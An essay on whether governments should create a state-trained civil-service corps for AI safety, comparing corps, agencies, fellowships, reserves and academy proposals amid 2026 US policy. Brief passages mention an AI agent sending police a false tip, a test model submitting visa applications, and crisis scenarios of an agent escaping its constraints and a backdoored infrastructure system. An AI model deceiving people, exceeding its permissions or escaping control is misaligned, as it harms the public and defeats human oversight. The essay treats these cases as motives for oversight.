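# Whether governments should build a dedicated civil-service corps for AI safety

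## What a specialist corps is and what governments have now

Companies that build advanced AI systems test their own models before release and then declare them safe enough to use. Ministers have to decide whether to rely on these declarations, but few can understand the evidence behind them, so they need people in government who can. One proposal for finding, training and keeping such people is a specialist corps, a permanent body of officials whom the state selects by competition, educates at its own expense, binds to public service for a number of years and manages throughout their careers. France staffs part of its technical administration this way, and its Corps des Mines, a small body of state engineers, is the best-known example. The rival proposals are to hire experts at high pay, borrow them for short periods, or leave the testing to outside auditors.

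Events in the United States during 2026 show how quickly such declarations can accumulate. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models (the most capable models) before their release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The one-page accord contains voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, and each promise will produce paperwork that somebody has to judge. Almost six weeks later the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the administration had still not explained how it would monitor compliance.

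### The work and the skills it takes

An AI safety official is a public employee who tests AI systems, assesses developers' safety claims, investigates incidents or advises on these matters.

Evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, is the most familiar of them. It is hardest with agents, programs that carry out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the final booking was correct. An agent can pass that check despite making a huge mistake along the way, which an evaluator can find only by going through every step. Kapoor said there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even in simple cases like this one.

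Other tests need scientists from outside computing. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a plan for a much larger American testing centre from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, gives an example. Evaluators of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the developer Anthropic, could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon, and Anthropic added safeguards. Anyone reviewing such a finding for a government has to know which steps in making a pathogen are hard, as well as how to test a model.

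Some evaluations also require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A government that holds weights on its own machines becomes a target for foreign spies. The site would need relatively few computers. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its 2024 models. But the site can't host weights safely unless it can withstand an attack by a hostile state, so a testing body needs security engineers as well as researchers.

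Incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong. In one 2026 case, an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes another, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The investigator has to reconstruct from computer logs what the agent did, on whose instructions, and which safeguard failed. This depends on legal powers as much as on forensic skill, because the company owns the logs. The Federation wants the White House to examine whether AI incidents need a reporting system with powers to compel evidence, and compares this to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

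An inspector looks at the company more than at the model. Under the accord, each signatory has to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor. An official who reads the audit must know what a working control looks like and enough to ask for the records the auditor skipped. Bank supervisors do something similar. The Hindustan Times reports in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and now head of Trump's AI task force, has pointed to risk-management models at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve.

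Rule drafting needs lawyers who understand the measurements, or engineers who can write law. For example, a proposal now before that task force would legally require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. Users of any popular chatbot constantly try to get round its safeguards, so the drafter would have to find a threshold that separates the serious attempts from the rest. A drafter who did not know how common these attempts are would write a rule that sent the receiving office far more notices than it could handle.

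Specialists also advise ministers, who want to know, sometimes within hours, what a test result means for a decision. The adviser has to know both what the test could not have detected and how the government reaches decisions. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the first two AI advisers of Trump's second term, came from venture capital. The Associated Press observed that their expertise was in technology investment, not in the technical evaluation of models.

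No single person has all these skills. The Federation of American Scientists would give 40 to 60 per cent of the posts at its proposed centre to technical research, 25 to 35 per cent to security work such as simulated attacks, 10 to 15 per cent to policy and strategy, and 15 to 20 per cent to support, which includes lawyers and people who run the computers. A corps for AI safety would also need several kinds of specialist, with enough common training to read one another's work.

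### What makes a body of officials a corps

A corps in the full sense has five features. Candidates compete to join the corps itself, rather than for one vacancy as most job applicants do. The state then pays for their training, which may take years. In return, trainees accept a service obligation to work for the state for a fixed period, and those who leave early normally have to pay something back.

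Outsiders are most likely to overlook career management across ministries. In many civil services, officials who leave a post lose the grade attached to it, whereas members of a corps keep their rank when they move. A central office places members, decides when they move and promotes them, so an engineer could spend three years testing models, three inspecting power stations and three on a minister's staff without ever applying for a job as an outsider. The fifth feature, a shared professional identity, grows out of the other four. Members have been through the same training, know one another and care what their colleagues think of their work. This can help an official resist a minister who is pressing for a convenient answer, but it can also make the corps insular.

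Governments already use four other arrangements that have some of these features:

| Arrangement | Entry | State-paid training | Duty to serve | Who manages the career | Shared identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | Competition for the corps | Long, before the first post | Fixed years, in return for training | One office, across ministries | Strong, often lifelong |
| Agency | Vacancy by vacancy | Mostly on the job | Employment contract only | The agency | With the agency |
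| Fellowship | Competition for a short tour | Brief induction | Usually none after the tour | The fellow | Alumni network |
| Reserve corps | Vetting for a list | Occasional exercises | On call in a crisis | The outside employer | Weak |
| Civil-service profession | Vacancy by vacancy | Optional courses | Employment contract only | Each ministry, to common standards | Moderate |

In practice these categories overlap, since an agency may run its own training school and a fellow may stay on as a permanent official. For AI safety, the most important distinction is between an agency and a corps, because a government can have either without the other. An agency is an organisation with a task and a budget, while a corps is a supply of people who can staff many organisations. A government that founded a corps could send the first members to the testing institute it already runs.

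A government could also adopt some of the five features without the others. It could offer scholarships in exchange for service and leave graduates to manage their own careers afterward. The proposed US Digital Service Academy, a public university for technologists, would have provided education in exchange for years of government work. Or a government could keep its present hiring methods and add only the central office that moves specialists between ministries. Arguments for a corps are therefore often arguments for one or two of its features, and evidence that one feature works is not evidence that the whole corps would work.

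### The institutes of late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the British government. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

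CAISSI receives $10 million a year and had no permanent leader in November 2026. The Associated Press puts its funding at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would make the British figure roughly $80 million. In 2025, when the American centre also had $10 million, the Federation of American Scientists put the ratio nearer one-tenth. Neither comparison is exact, but in both the American budget is far smaller, although the United States has the larger AI industry.

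The Federation's plan estimates that a larger centre, with 80 to 150 technical staff, would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. That would multiply the centre's budget at least sixfold. If the Associated Press has the ratio right, Britain already spends an amount within that yearly range. The plan also shows how far American thinking is from a corps, because it would hire specialists whom others have trained, using special hiring powers, higher pay scales and retention bonuses.

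The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so it needs inspectors and lawyers at least as much as testers. France set up INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, in 2025. INESIA is a network of existing public bodies and has no workforce of its own. Although France has run technical corps for longer than any other government, it handled AI evaluation by linking the specialists it already had.

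All four are organisations with tasks rather than corps, and an official in any of them has a career in that organisation or one of its member bodies. No government appears to have combined the five features for AI safety, but this inference is based on the most prominent institutes and could miss a smaller scheme inside a ministry.

### From the "AI Force" to the Super Intelligence Force

For two weeks in the autumn of 2026, the United States seemed to be considering something closer to a corps. In September, Trump suggested an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, as Graham (2026) reported in *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'*. The Space Force is a branch of the American military created during Trump's first term. A military branch recruits and trains its own members, holds them to a term of service, gives them rank and moves them between posts. A civilian body organized the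 same way would have met most of the definition.

The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October is a committee. His statement, reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), gives it the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government". Clayton leads it with three other senior officials: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the president and his chief of staff. All four also run other offices, and Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer, has no background in the technology industry.

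The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. According to a White House summary reported by the broadcaster CNA in *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the Force will last 120 days. It should therefore end around 12 February 2027. Michael chairs a committee on reporting and response, and Ferguson chairs one on law enforcement and responsibility. Kupor heads the office that oversees federal hiring, so he would be the natural person to design a corps, but his committee deals with critical infrastructure.

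The members also commissioned a study, led by Sacks, from the president's outside council of science and technology advisers. It will cover the security of computer systems and essential infrastructure, biological threats, technology with both civilian and military uses, and what Stan quotes as "model control and accountability". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that, according to the White House, no new laws or rules came up at the meeting.

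The White House had released little detail about the Force by mid-October, and the charter's contents are known mainly through the press. The Hindustan Times wrote that the Force owes Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. An earlier Hindustan Times article, *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's account of the same charter. According to that account, the Force will review how companies now report hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main vehicle for managing risk. The reported tasks are limited to review and recommendation, and do not include recruiting or training specialists.

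Its most concrete public step by early December was a timetable. Members met the six signatories on 3 December, and the companies agreed to have their internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The first audits could begin only weeks before the Force's term ends.

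Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, objected in October that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. According to the Journal, the charter allows the administration to extend the Force beyond 120 days or hand its functions to a government agency, which would then have to find people able to read the audits.

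## The case for a state-trained corps

People with expertise in AI safety are scarce, and supporters of a corps think the state should train its own instead of competing to hire them. They argue that a corps could supply many agencies at once, that its members would owe little to the AI companies, that their knowledge would remain in the civil service when governments change, and that officials in different ministries would share a technical language. Each reason rests on a different assumption, so a government could reject one and still accept another.

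The most detailed plan for training technical officials this way came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice-chair. The commission wanted people who could build and buy software for the government, mainly for defence, so its arguments only partly apply to AI safety.

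### Scale

American agencies are slow to fill technical posts and mostly fill them one at a time. In October 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gathered federal technology chiefs and a few outside experts to discuss an academy for digital staff. GAO's *Digital Services* (2021) reports that one participant's agency had more than 2,000 open posts requiring digital skills. A participant also said that hiring took nine months on average and that one recent senior appointment had taken nineteen.

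An academy would add to the supply of technical workers. Faster hiring helps a single agency, but it does much less for the government as a whole if every agency draws on the same small pool. Participants at the GAO meeting had already seen staff leave for agencies that paid more. *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, concluded that the government could not "recruit its way out" of the shortage because the country had too few people with technical skills. It cited 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020 and only 71,000 new computer science graduates a year.

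For AI safety, the strength of this argument depends on how many agencies need specialists. A central testing institute alone would hardly justify a corps, because a good recruiter could probably find its staff one by one. But AI oversight is spread across several agencies. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) described American AI policy as a patchwork that included driverless-car laws, drone rules, weapons policy and research funding, and they thought the agencies' competence needed improving. If the bodies that oversee cars, medicines, banks and power grids each want five or ten people who can interpret an AI evaluation, ordinary hiring seems much less likely to be enough.

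The case for a corps assumes that agencies lack trained people, rather than posts or worthwhile work for them, and the evidence for this is mixed. GAO's participants said that the White House budget office limits how many staff an agency may employ, so an agency at its limit could not take academy graduates even if it had the money. One agency hired civil servants for AI work before it had the computers and projects ready, and most of those hires left. Training more people would also not remove what the NSCAI itself thought was the biggest obstacle to recruitment, which is the belief, often correct, that technologists in government cannot do meaningful work with modern tools.

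### Loyalty

An evaluator who comes from an AI company usually has former colleagues there, and may own shares in it or hope to return. Someone whom the state has educated since the age of eighteen, and whose friends and promotion prospects are in public service, has fewer such ties. Supporters of a corps expect the difference to matter when a bad test result would delay a valuable product. The service obligation also gives some protection, because a company cannot easily recruit an official who has three more years to serve. However, the company could offer to pay whatever the official would owe for leaving early, which would be a small expense for a large AI company.

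All this assumes that early training shapes whose side officials take, and that the effect lasts after the obligation ends. The only way to test that is to follow corps members' later careers.

The best-known American advocates of an academy did not make the loyalty argument, and some of what they wanted runs against it. Schmidt told a House hearing in September 2020 that moving between government and the private sector, in both directions, should be as easy as possible, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Commission Pushes for Digital Workforce Reform*. Schramm and Lyons, two retired military officers who supported the academy, went further in *Making a U.S. Digital Service Academy Work* (2020). They thought free movement in and out of government should be its graduates' defining trait, because each return would bring new experience. That is sensible for people who build government software,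 but for people who inspect AI companies it would be a revolving door, with staff moving between a public body and the firms it oversees. A government that borrowed the academy plan for safety work would have to change this part of it.

The commission also warned that agencies which rely wholly on contractors for digital expertise lose the ability to judge the technology, and so cannot make buying decisions independently of the contractors. Similarly, a regulator whose staff could not question an auditor's conclusions would have to accept them, however honest the auditor was. This is a strong reason to employ experts inside government, but those experts could come from industry, so it does not show that the state has to train them.

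### Continuity

Ministers and their advisers leave when governments change, and recent American arrangements for AI have been even shorter-lived. The Commerce Department's testing centre has had three names, and the Super Intelligence Force has a term of 120 days. Permanent officials could remember which company left failed tests out of an earlier safety report, or why a predecessor set a reporting threshold where it is. At an event in July 2020, Work said the academy would bring in people who wanted to serve in government "as a career", MeriTalk reported. Temporary appointments tend not to keep people in government. At one agency in the GAO discussion, staff on fixed terms left for better-paid work in industry when their terms ended.

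A corps could also make a central office responsible for succession planning. *Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government* (Raff, 2018) describes what happens when no one has that responsibility. A manager builds up a group of AI specialists and is promoted, and the replacement cannot or will not continue the work. Some of the staff follow their old manager and others leave for industry, leaving what Raff called an "AI vacuum". He asked managers to train their own successors. In a corps, the central office that moves members between posts would know when a vacancy was coming and could prepare someone to fill it.

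Continuity is valuable only if governments keep the corps in place and its members' knowledge stays useful, and neither is certain. Philip Altbach, a scholar of higher education at Boston College, warned that the proposed academy might become politicised, according to Times Higher Education's *Call for new US tech university to feed graduates into government* (2020). Technical knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. Schramm and Lyons wanted many of the academy's teachers to serve limited terms because experts who step away from the front of their field soon begin to lose their skills. Knowledge of the law, companies' habits and past mistakes lasts longer, so continuity matters more for inspectors and incident investigators than for test designers, who would need regular periods of research to keep up.

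### A common language

Officials trained in the same methods could check one another's claims even if they worked in different ministries. Suppose a developer tells the health and defence ministries that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Trained officials in both ministries would ask how the model holds up against repeated attempts, and they could compare the answers. Without such training, one ministry might find the 99 per cent figure reassuring and the other alarming, and a minister would have no good way to choose between them.

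Schramm and Lyons valued academy graduates as a common baseline for the government's AI staff, though they did not expect them to make up most of it. They thought the graduates' shared experience could help new techniques spread quickly between agencies. They also expected graduates and former teachers to stay in touch across agencies and disciplines, so an official would have someone to call when a company's claim looked odd.

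This assumes that people can share standards without sharing blind spots. If the school taught a poor testing method, every ministry would make the same mistake, and colleagues who checked one another's work would not catch it. Schramm and Lyons feared an "ivory tower", with permanent teachers who measured the academy only against its own standards, and they wanted outsiders to rotate through it. The danger is greater in AI safety than in established engineering fields, because AI safety has no settled way to test agents. A school opened now would have to teach some methods that its graduates would later need to abandon.

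### The US Digital Service Academy

The commission published its design for an academy in July 2020 and kept it in its final report of March 2021. In its July memo, NSCAI (2020) called the wider effort, which included re-imagining the government's digital workforce, "the work of a generation".

The US Digital Service Academy would be an accredited, degree-granting university. An independent federal agency would run it, on the model of the five academies that train American military officers. Its money would come from government and private sources. An interagency board would decide what skills the government needed, with advice from technology leaders in companies and universities. Graduates would be civilians. The commission left out a route to becoming a military officer partly because the existing academies already produced about 200 graduates a year in similar fields, as Air & Space Forces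 Magazine reported. Without one, the campus would also need less land for training and parade grounds.

Students would pay nothing for tuition, room or board. All would study American history, government, law, composition, mathematics, computer science and the physical and biological sciences. They would then choose a technical major such as AI, cybersecurity, data science or molecular biology, which they could combine with a subject like economics or philosophy. They would spend summers as interns in companies and federal agencies. In their second year they would begin applying for security clearance, with the aim of all holding at least "secret" clearance, the second of three levels, by graduation. During the fourth year the academy would match students' preferences to agencies' needs.

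Graduates would then owe the government five years of full-time civilian service. They would start at grade GS-7 of the General Schedule, the fifteen-grade pay scale for most federal office staff, and could rise to GS-11 in that time. The starting grade is low compared with GS-9, which two participants in the GAO meeting said was the lowest grade for digital staff in 2021. GS-9 paid between $46,083 and $59,907 that year, before local adjustments.

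The academy's first class was to have about 500 students. In March 2021 Federal News Network reported that they would enrol three to five years after Congress authorised the academy. The commission's 2020 plan asked for $40 million over two years for initial administration only, so the sum is a poor guide to the cost of a campus or of each graduate. Altbach thought $40 million was too little to set up a university and would have given it to community colleges, which already train many people for technology jobs.

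An academy by itself would provide two features of a corps, state-paid training and a service obligation. The commission proposed a separate reform to provide a third, career management. Departments and some agencies would each create a Digital Corps to recruit specialists, place them in posts, set standards for them and manage their careers. The commission used the Army's Medical Corps as its model because it has its own rules for promoting doctors, who do not fit the Army's ordinary career path. The commission also wanted a reserve corps of part-time outside experts.

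Even together, these proposals stop short of a corps on the French pattern. Members of one department's Digital Corps would not automatically keep their rank when they moved to another department, and no single office would place specialists across the whole government. This hardly mattered for the commission's purposes, since the Pentagon alone could offer a full career in software. But a small regulator might have perhaps five specialist posts, and an AI safety official there would soon have to move elsewhere for promotion. A cross-government office would therefore be more valuable for AI safety than it was in the original plan.

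Congress showed interest in the academy but had not founded it by mid-2025. In 2021 Work told reporters that members had taken a particular interest in the idea, and Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, called for support for the commission's recommendations in general, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who chaired a subcommittee on military personnel, asked GAO to gather the views of federal technology leaders, which it did at a half-day meeting of fifteen people. The participants thought an academy could help, but some favoured a master's degree over an undergraduate one, and they said agencies would first have to estimate how many graduates they could take on each year. Their views are useful because they are likely employers, but such a small group is weak evidence of the whole government's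 needs.

### The Advanced Technology Academy and the Space Academy

In July 2025, Stefanik and Prince (2025) revived the idea in *Cyber warfare has arrived. Here's the United States' best defense*, calling for a United States Advanced Technology Academy on a campus along the Erie Canal in upstate New York. Elise Stefanik, then a Republican member of the House of Representatives from that region, had written the bill behind the commission, and Stephen Prince ran an investment firm. They kept the free tuition and the five years of service, and wanted graduates to work in places such as the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency.

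Their main argument was the scale of the shortage. The Pentagon was short of 30,000 cyber workers in 2024, they wrote, while many of the best young engineers were working on social media feeds. Unlike the commission, they wanted Congress eventually to give the academy the power to commission military officers. They suggested that Trump could found the academy by executive order and leave Congress to put it into law later, or that companies, philanthropists and investors could launch it with private money.

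By December 2026 there was no sign of a bill, an executive order or funding for the academy, although early work inside an agency might not be public.

Trump did order plans for a different academy. *Establishing the United States Space Academy* (2026), a White House executive order of 28 August, describes a federal academy under NASA that would develop "a professional corps of civically grounded leaders". The order gives a presidential commission until 26 December to propose a curriculum, entry requirements and service obligations in the armed forces or the civil service, and to list the laws Congress would need to pass. NASA has asked states about possible sites and aims to break ground as early as 2027, perhaps teaching in temporary quarters from 2028, according to WPDH's *State Senator Skoufis Backs Stewart Airport As New York's Space Academy Candidate*.

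The order weakens the objection that no American government would consider an academy for civil servants, though it has nothing to do with AI safety. If Congress has to approve the Space Academy, the debate will also show how much Congress is willing to spend on such an academy and what length of service it thinks fair. But NASA already has a large workforce that graduates could join, while the American AI testing centre could afford to hire very few.

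### Cheaper ways to grow specialists

Some people who want the government to develop its own specialists see no need for a new university. Raff, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, proposed developing talent among agencies' existing staff because of the limits of federal pay. The average data scientist earned $120,931 in 2018, about the same as an official halfway up GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule. An agency that matched this salary would have to hire the newcomer into a senior post with no further promotion to offer, and Raff doubted that the pay scale would change soon.

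Raff's method was to find an "AI champion" in each organisation, someone able to lead projects and teach colleagues. Managers would give the champion suitable computers, freedom to investigate a problem before promising a solution, and the right to say no. They would also pay for courses, approve conference travel more quickly and set up joint projects with university laboratories, whose students might later apply for jobs. Where an agency had no suitable employee, a contractor could be the champion, since the federal pay scale does not apply to contractors. Using contractors would suit Raff's employer, but it would be a poor fit for safety oversight if the contractor also worked for AI companies.

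Raff supports the claim that governments can develop expertise as well as buy it, but most of his proposals need only a willing manager and would work sooner than an academy. Their weakness is that they start with one capable person in each organisation, and a small regulator that has never employed an AI specialist may not recognise a good one.

A second alternative is to award more scholarships through CyberCorps, a federal programme that pays for students to study cybersecurity at existing universities in return for government service. An academy would offer much the same bargain at greater expense.

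The commission had considered using a network of existing universities instead of creating a new one, but rejected the idea because it would overlap with CyberCorps and because students on many campuses would not form a shared leadership culture. José-Marie Griffiths, a commissioner and the president of Dakota State University, said the main reason for choosing a single institution was its culture. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) told the House in *Joint Written Testimony* that scholarship programmes were too small and would not give students common ideas, shared experiences or a common mission.

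The complaint about size is weak, because Congress could pay for more scholarships, and the commission recommended expanding programmes like CyberCorps. The argument from culture is stronger. It matters more for AI safety than it did for digital service, because officials who judge the same company's claims in different ministries need to agree on standards of evidence, while programmers working on different government websites do not. But building that culture may not require four years on one campus. Scholarship students could study at ordinary universities and then spend a final year together at a government school. If AI safety needs hundreds of specialists rather than thousands, this looks like better value than a new university, though no government appears to have tried it in this field.

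### Training for safety oversight

The American academy plans would have trained people mainly to build, buy, run and defend technology for the government. A safety official has to judge technology that a company built and wants to sell. Much of the technical education would be the same, but the official also has to find what the company has missed or left out.

No curriculum for such a corps comes with any of these plans. The tasks of an AI safety official suggest most of one, and the commission's list of subjects already covers part of it:

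| Subject | What a member should be able to do | In the commission's academy plan |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Train a small model, change it and explain why it now behaves differently | Yes, as a major in AI |
| Measurement | Design an evaluation, estimate its error and explain what it could not detect | Partly, through mathematics and data science |
| Incident investigation | Reconstruct from logs what an agent did and which safeguard failed | Not listed |
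| Security | Get round a model's safeguards and protect its weights from theft | Partly, through cybersecurity |
| A science of hazards, such as biology | Judge whether a model's answer would help somebody cause serious harm | Partly, through majors such as molecular biology |
| Audit and law | Spot the records an auditor skipped and use legal powers to obtain them | Partly, through courses in government and law |
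| Advice | Give a minister a result and its uncertainty on one page | Partly, through composition |

Measurement should probably take the most training time, because every other task depends on it and ordinary computing degrees tend to cover it briefly. Students could learn it by repeating a company's published evaluation and checking whether they get the same result. They could practise incident investigation on logs in which a teacher has planted a fault. These exercises would also be easier to update than lectures when methods change.

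GAO's participants added skills that computing courses leave out, such as negotiating data-sharing agreements and recognising bias in the data. They had government databases in mind, but a safety official would need the same skills when a developer offers access to a model on conditions that prevent a proper test. If the company allows only a thousand queries, for example, the official has to know whether that is enough to detect a rare failure and be able to argue for more.

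Some GAO participants preferred a master's degree, which makes even more sense for AI safety. A 22-year-old at grade GS-7 would have little authority in a dispute with a company's chief scientist. A graduate school could admit computer scientists, biologists and lawyers who already know one subject well, then teach them enough of the others to work together. It would be smaller than a four-year university, and its students could begin useful work sooner. But they would arrive with some of their professional habits already formed, which weakens the loyalty argument.

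Safety work would also need more distance from industry than the commission wanted. Its academy would have accepted private money, taken advice from technology leaders and sent students to companies as interns. Schramm and Lyons suggested that leading AI experts at Microsoft, Google, Apple and Facebook might spend a tenth of their time teaching there. If a school for AI safety officials did the same, some of those companies would help train their own inspectors. The school would still need some help from developers, because much of the knowledge of how to build and test the most capable models is inside those companies. It could take teachers from public testing institutes and universities where possible, invite company staff for single courses, and refuse company money. Students could spend a summer with a developer to see how it tests its models, if the government then kept them off that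 developer's cases for some years.

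## The case for hiring, borrowing or contracting experts instead

A government that founded a training school next year would wait several years for its first graduates, while companies kept releasing new models. Opponents of a corps would rather use people who already know how to test AI models. The government could hire them as officials on special terms, bring them in for short periods, or license private bodies that employ them. It could also teach its existing staff enough about AI to need fewer specialists.

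### One institute of proven researchers

Britain and the United States each gather experienced researchers in a single testing body. In a vacancy notice, the American body, CAISSI (then called CAISI), sought technical staff to evaluate American and foreign models, build testing software and brief officials. Applicants for the lower of two grades needed a year of specialised experience at the GS-12 level and could not substitute a degree. Graduates of the proposed Digital Service Academy would have ended their service obligation at least one grade below that level.

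The centre hires under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual competition. Managers can choose anyone who meets the minimum requirements, without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans. They can extend an appointment for up to four years before they must hold a new competition. The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has its own performance-based pay system.

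UK AISI pays its technical staff an allowance on top of the civil-service salary. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, described a pilot of "Class Approvals", which sped up hiring but kept the usual interviews and oversight. He also thought that hiding applicants' names and using standardised interview panels, which are meant to make hiring fair, can make people with rare technical skills harder to spot. Published work or code is often the best evidence of a researcher's ability, and recruiters cannot look it up without a name.

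Experts are also more useful when they work together. If a government gave five people to each of ten regulators, in the mix of skills that the Federation of American Scientists wanted for its proposed centre, each regulator would have two or three researchers, one or two security engineers and nobody working full-time on policy. None of the ten could run a difficult evaluation alone, and a researcher might have no colleague able to spot a flaw in their method. In one building, the same fifty people could check one another's work, share one set of secure computers and negotiate access with each developer once instead of ten times.

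A supporter of a corps could accept most of this and still argue that regulators need their own staff who can understand the institute's reports. Suppose an electricity company wants to let an AI agent reroute power. The institute may have tested the underlying model, but the energy regulator has to decide whether to allow the agent in this particular control room, with these permissions and this emergency switch. If nobody at the regulator understands the evaluation, officials may ignore it or assume that a pass covers risks the testers never examined. The institute could lend the regulator someone, but it would then have less staff time for the next model, and other regulators would want the same help.

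American employment terms also give testers little protection. New recruits may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. Someone who reported an unwelcome result during that year would be easy to remove. Corps members would be better protected because they keep their rank when they leave a post.

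The institute is still the better choice for testing the newest models. It needs perhaps a hundred people with rare skills, and the state can hire them faster than it can train them.

### Borrowed experts

Many AI specialists don't want a long government career but might help for a few weeks in an emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the Institute for Law & AI also published, sets out a plan for bringing them in during national security crises. Its scenarios include an AI agent that escapes its constraints and spreads across networks, and a hidden backdoor in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure.

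The report gives four reasons for not relying on permanent staff alone. Keeping hundreds of specialists on salaries that compete with industry would be too expensive, and federal pay ceilings would probably prevent it. AI changes so fast that the people with the most current knowledge are those working on the newest systems, and most of them are outside government. A government that borrows experts can also choose them once it knows the threat, which matters because the theft of a model and an AI-designed pathogen require different experts. Finally, permanent hiring is slow and rigid, whereas a government that has prepared could call in outsiders within days or weeks.

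The argument about cost is weaker than it sounds. At $500,000 each, a deliberately high guess, 200 specialists would cost $100 million a year. That is ten times CAISI's budget, but no more than the Federation of American Scientists proposed spending each year on a larger centre. The pay ceilings are a more serious obstacle, because only Congress can lift most of them. The argument about current knowledge is also strong, at least for people who design tests.

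American law already offers several ways to bring in outside experts temporarily. The surge report compares the most promising, and each has a serious limitation:

| Route | Who can come | Main limit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Excludes companies; lasts two years, with one extension of up to two more | The agency, the lender or both |
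| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone suitably qualified | Cannot do the work of the agency's regular staff | The agency, unless the expert waives pay |
| Schedule A appointment | Almost anyone, under most versions | Some versions allow only 30 to 60 days, or 130 days, a year | The agency |
| Contract | The contractor's staff | Cannot take decisions reserved for officials | The agency, through the contractor |

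Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency could borrow an evaluator from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but nobody from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The paperwork usually takes three to six months. The lender can also end the assignment at any time, and might want its experts back during the crisis for which the government borrowed them.

Under the rule on consultants, an agency with its own testers cannot appoint a consultant to do the same testing, so this route may work best for the agencies least able to supervise the work. Contracts avoid that problem and can be quick if the agency already has one in place. An order under an existing contract takes weeks, or at most a month or two, while setting up a new contract of this kind usually takes several months or more.

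### The National AI Reserve Corps

The surge report's most ambitious recommendation is a National AI Reserve Corps, a list of experts from companies, universities and non-profits whom the government has vetted in advance. Members would keep their ordinary jobs until an office in a federal agency called them up. They would serve as special government employees, a legal category for people who work up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. While serving, they might earn ordinary federal pay, and the government would encourage their employers to make up the difference.

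Vetting outside experts early would save the most time. A "secret" clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Only American citizens can obtain many of these clearances, so a list of pre-vetted experts would leave out a large share of the AI experts who live in the United States.

Members would also train together, perhaps twice a year. Former officials had warned that civilian reservists from different institutions easily become confused about who is in charge. The exercises could take place alongside big AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway.

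It is less clear which part of government should run the corps. The White House has prestige, but a new president could drop the scheme. The Department of Homeland Security has emergency powers and experience in calling up extra staff, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they and their peers would be less willing to work for it. The Department of Energy has many scientists, but emergencies are not its main business. NIST understands AI testing but has little experience with crises.

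The reserve that the NSCAI proposed in 2021 would have required more regular service, at least 38 days a year, or one weekend a month plus two weeks in the summer. The newer plan has a maximum of 130 days but no minimum apart from the exercises. Thirty-eight days would burden employers in quiet years, but it would give reservists time to finish small projects and learn how an agency works. For incident investigation that seems worth the burden, since people who have never dealt with the agency's lawyers or computers would have to learn about them in the middle of a crisis.

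### The US Tech Force

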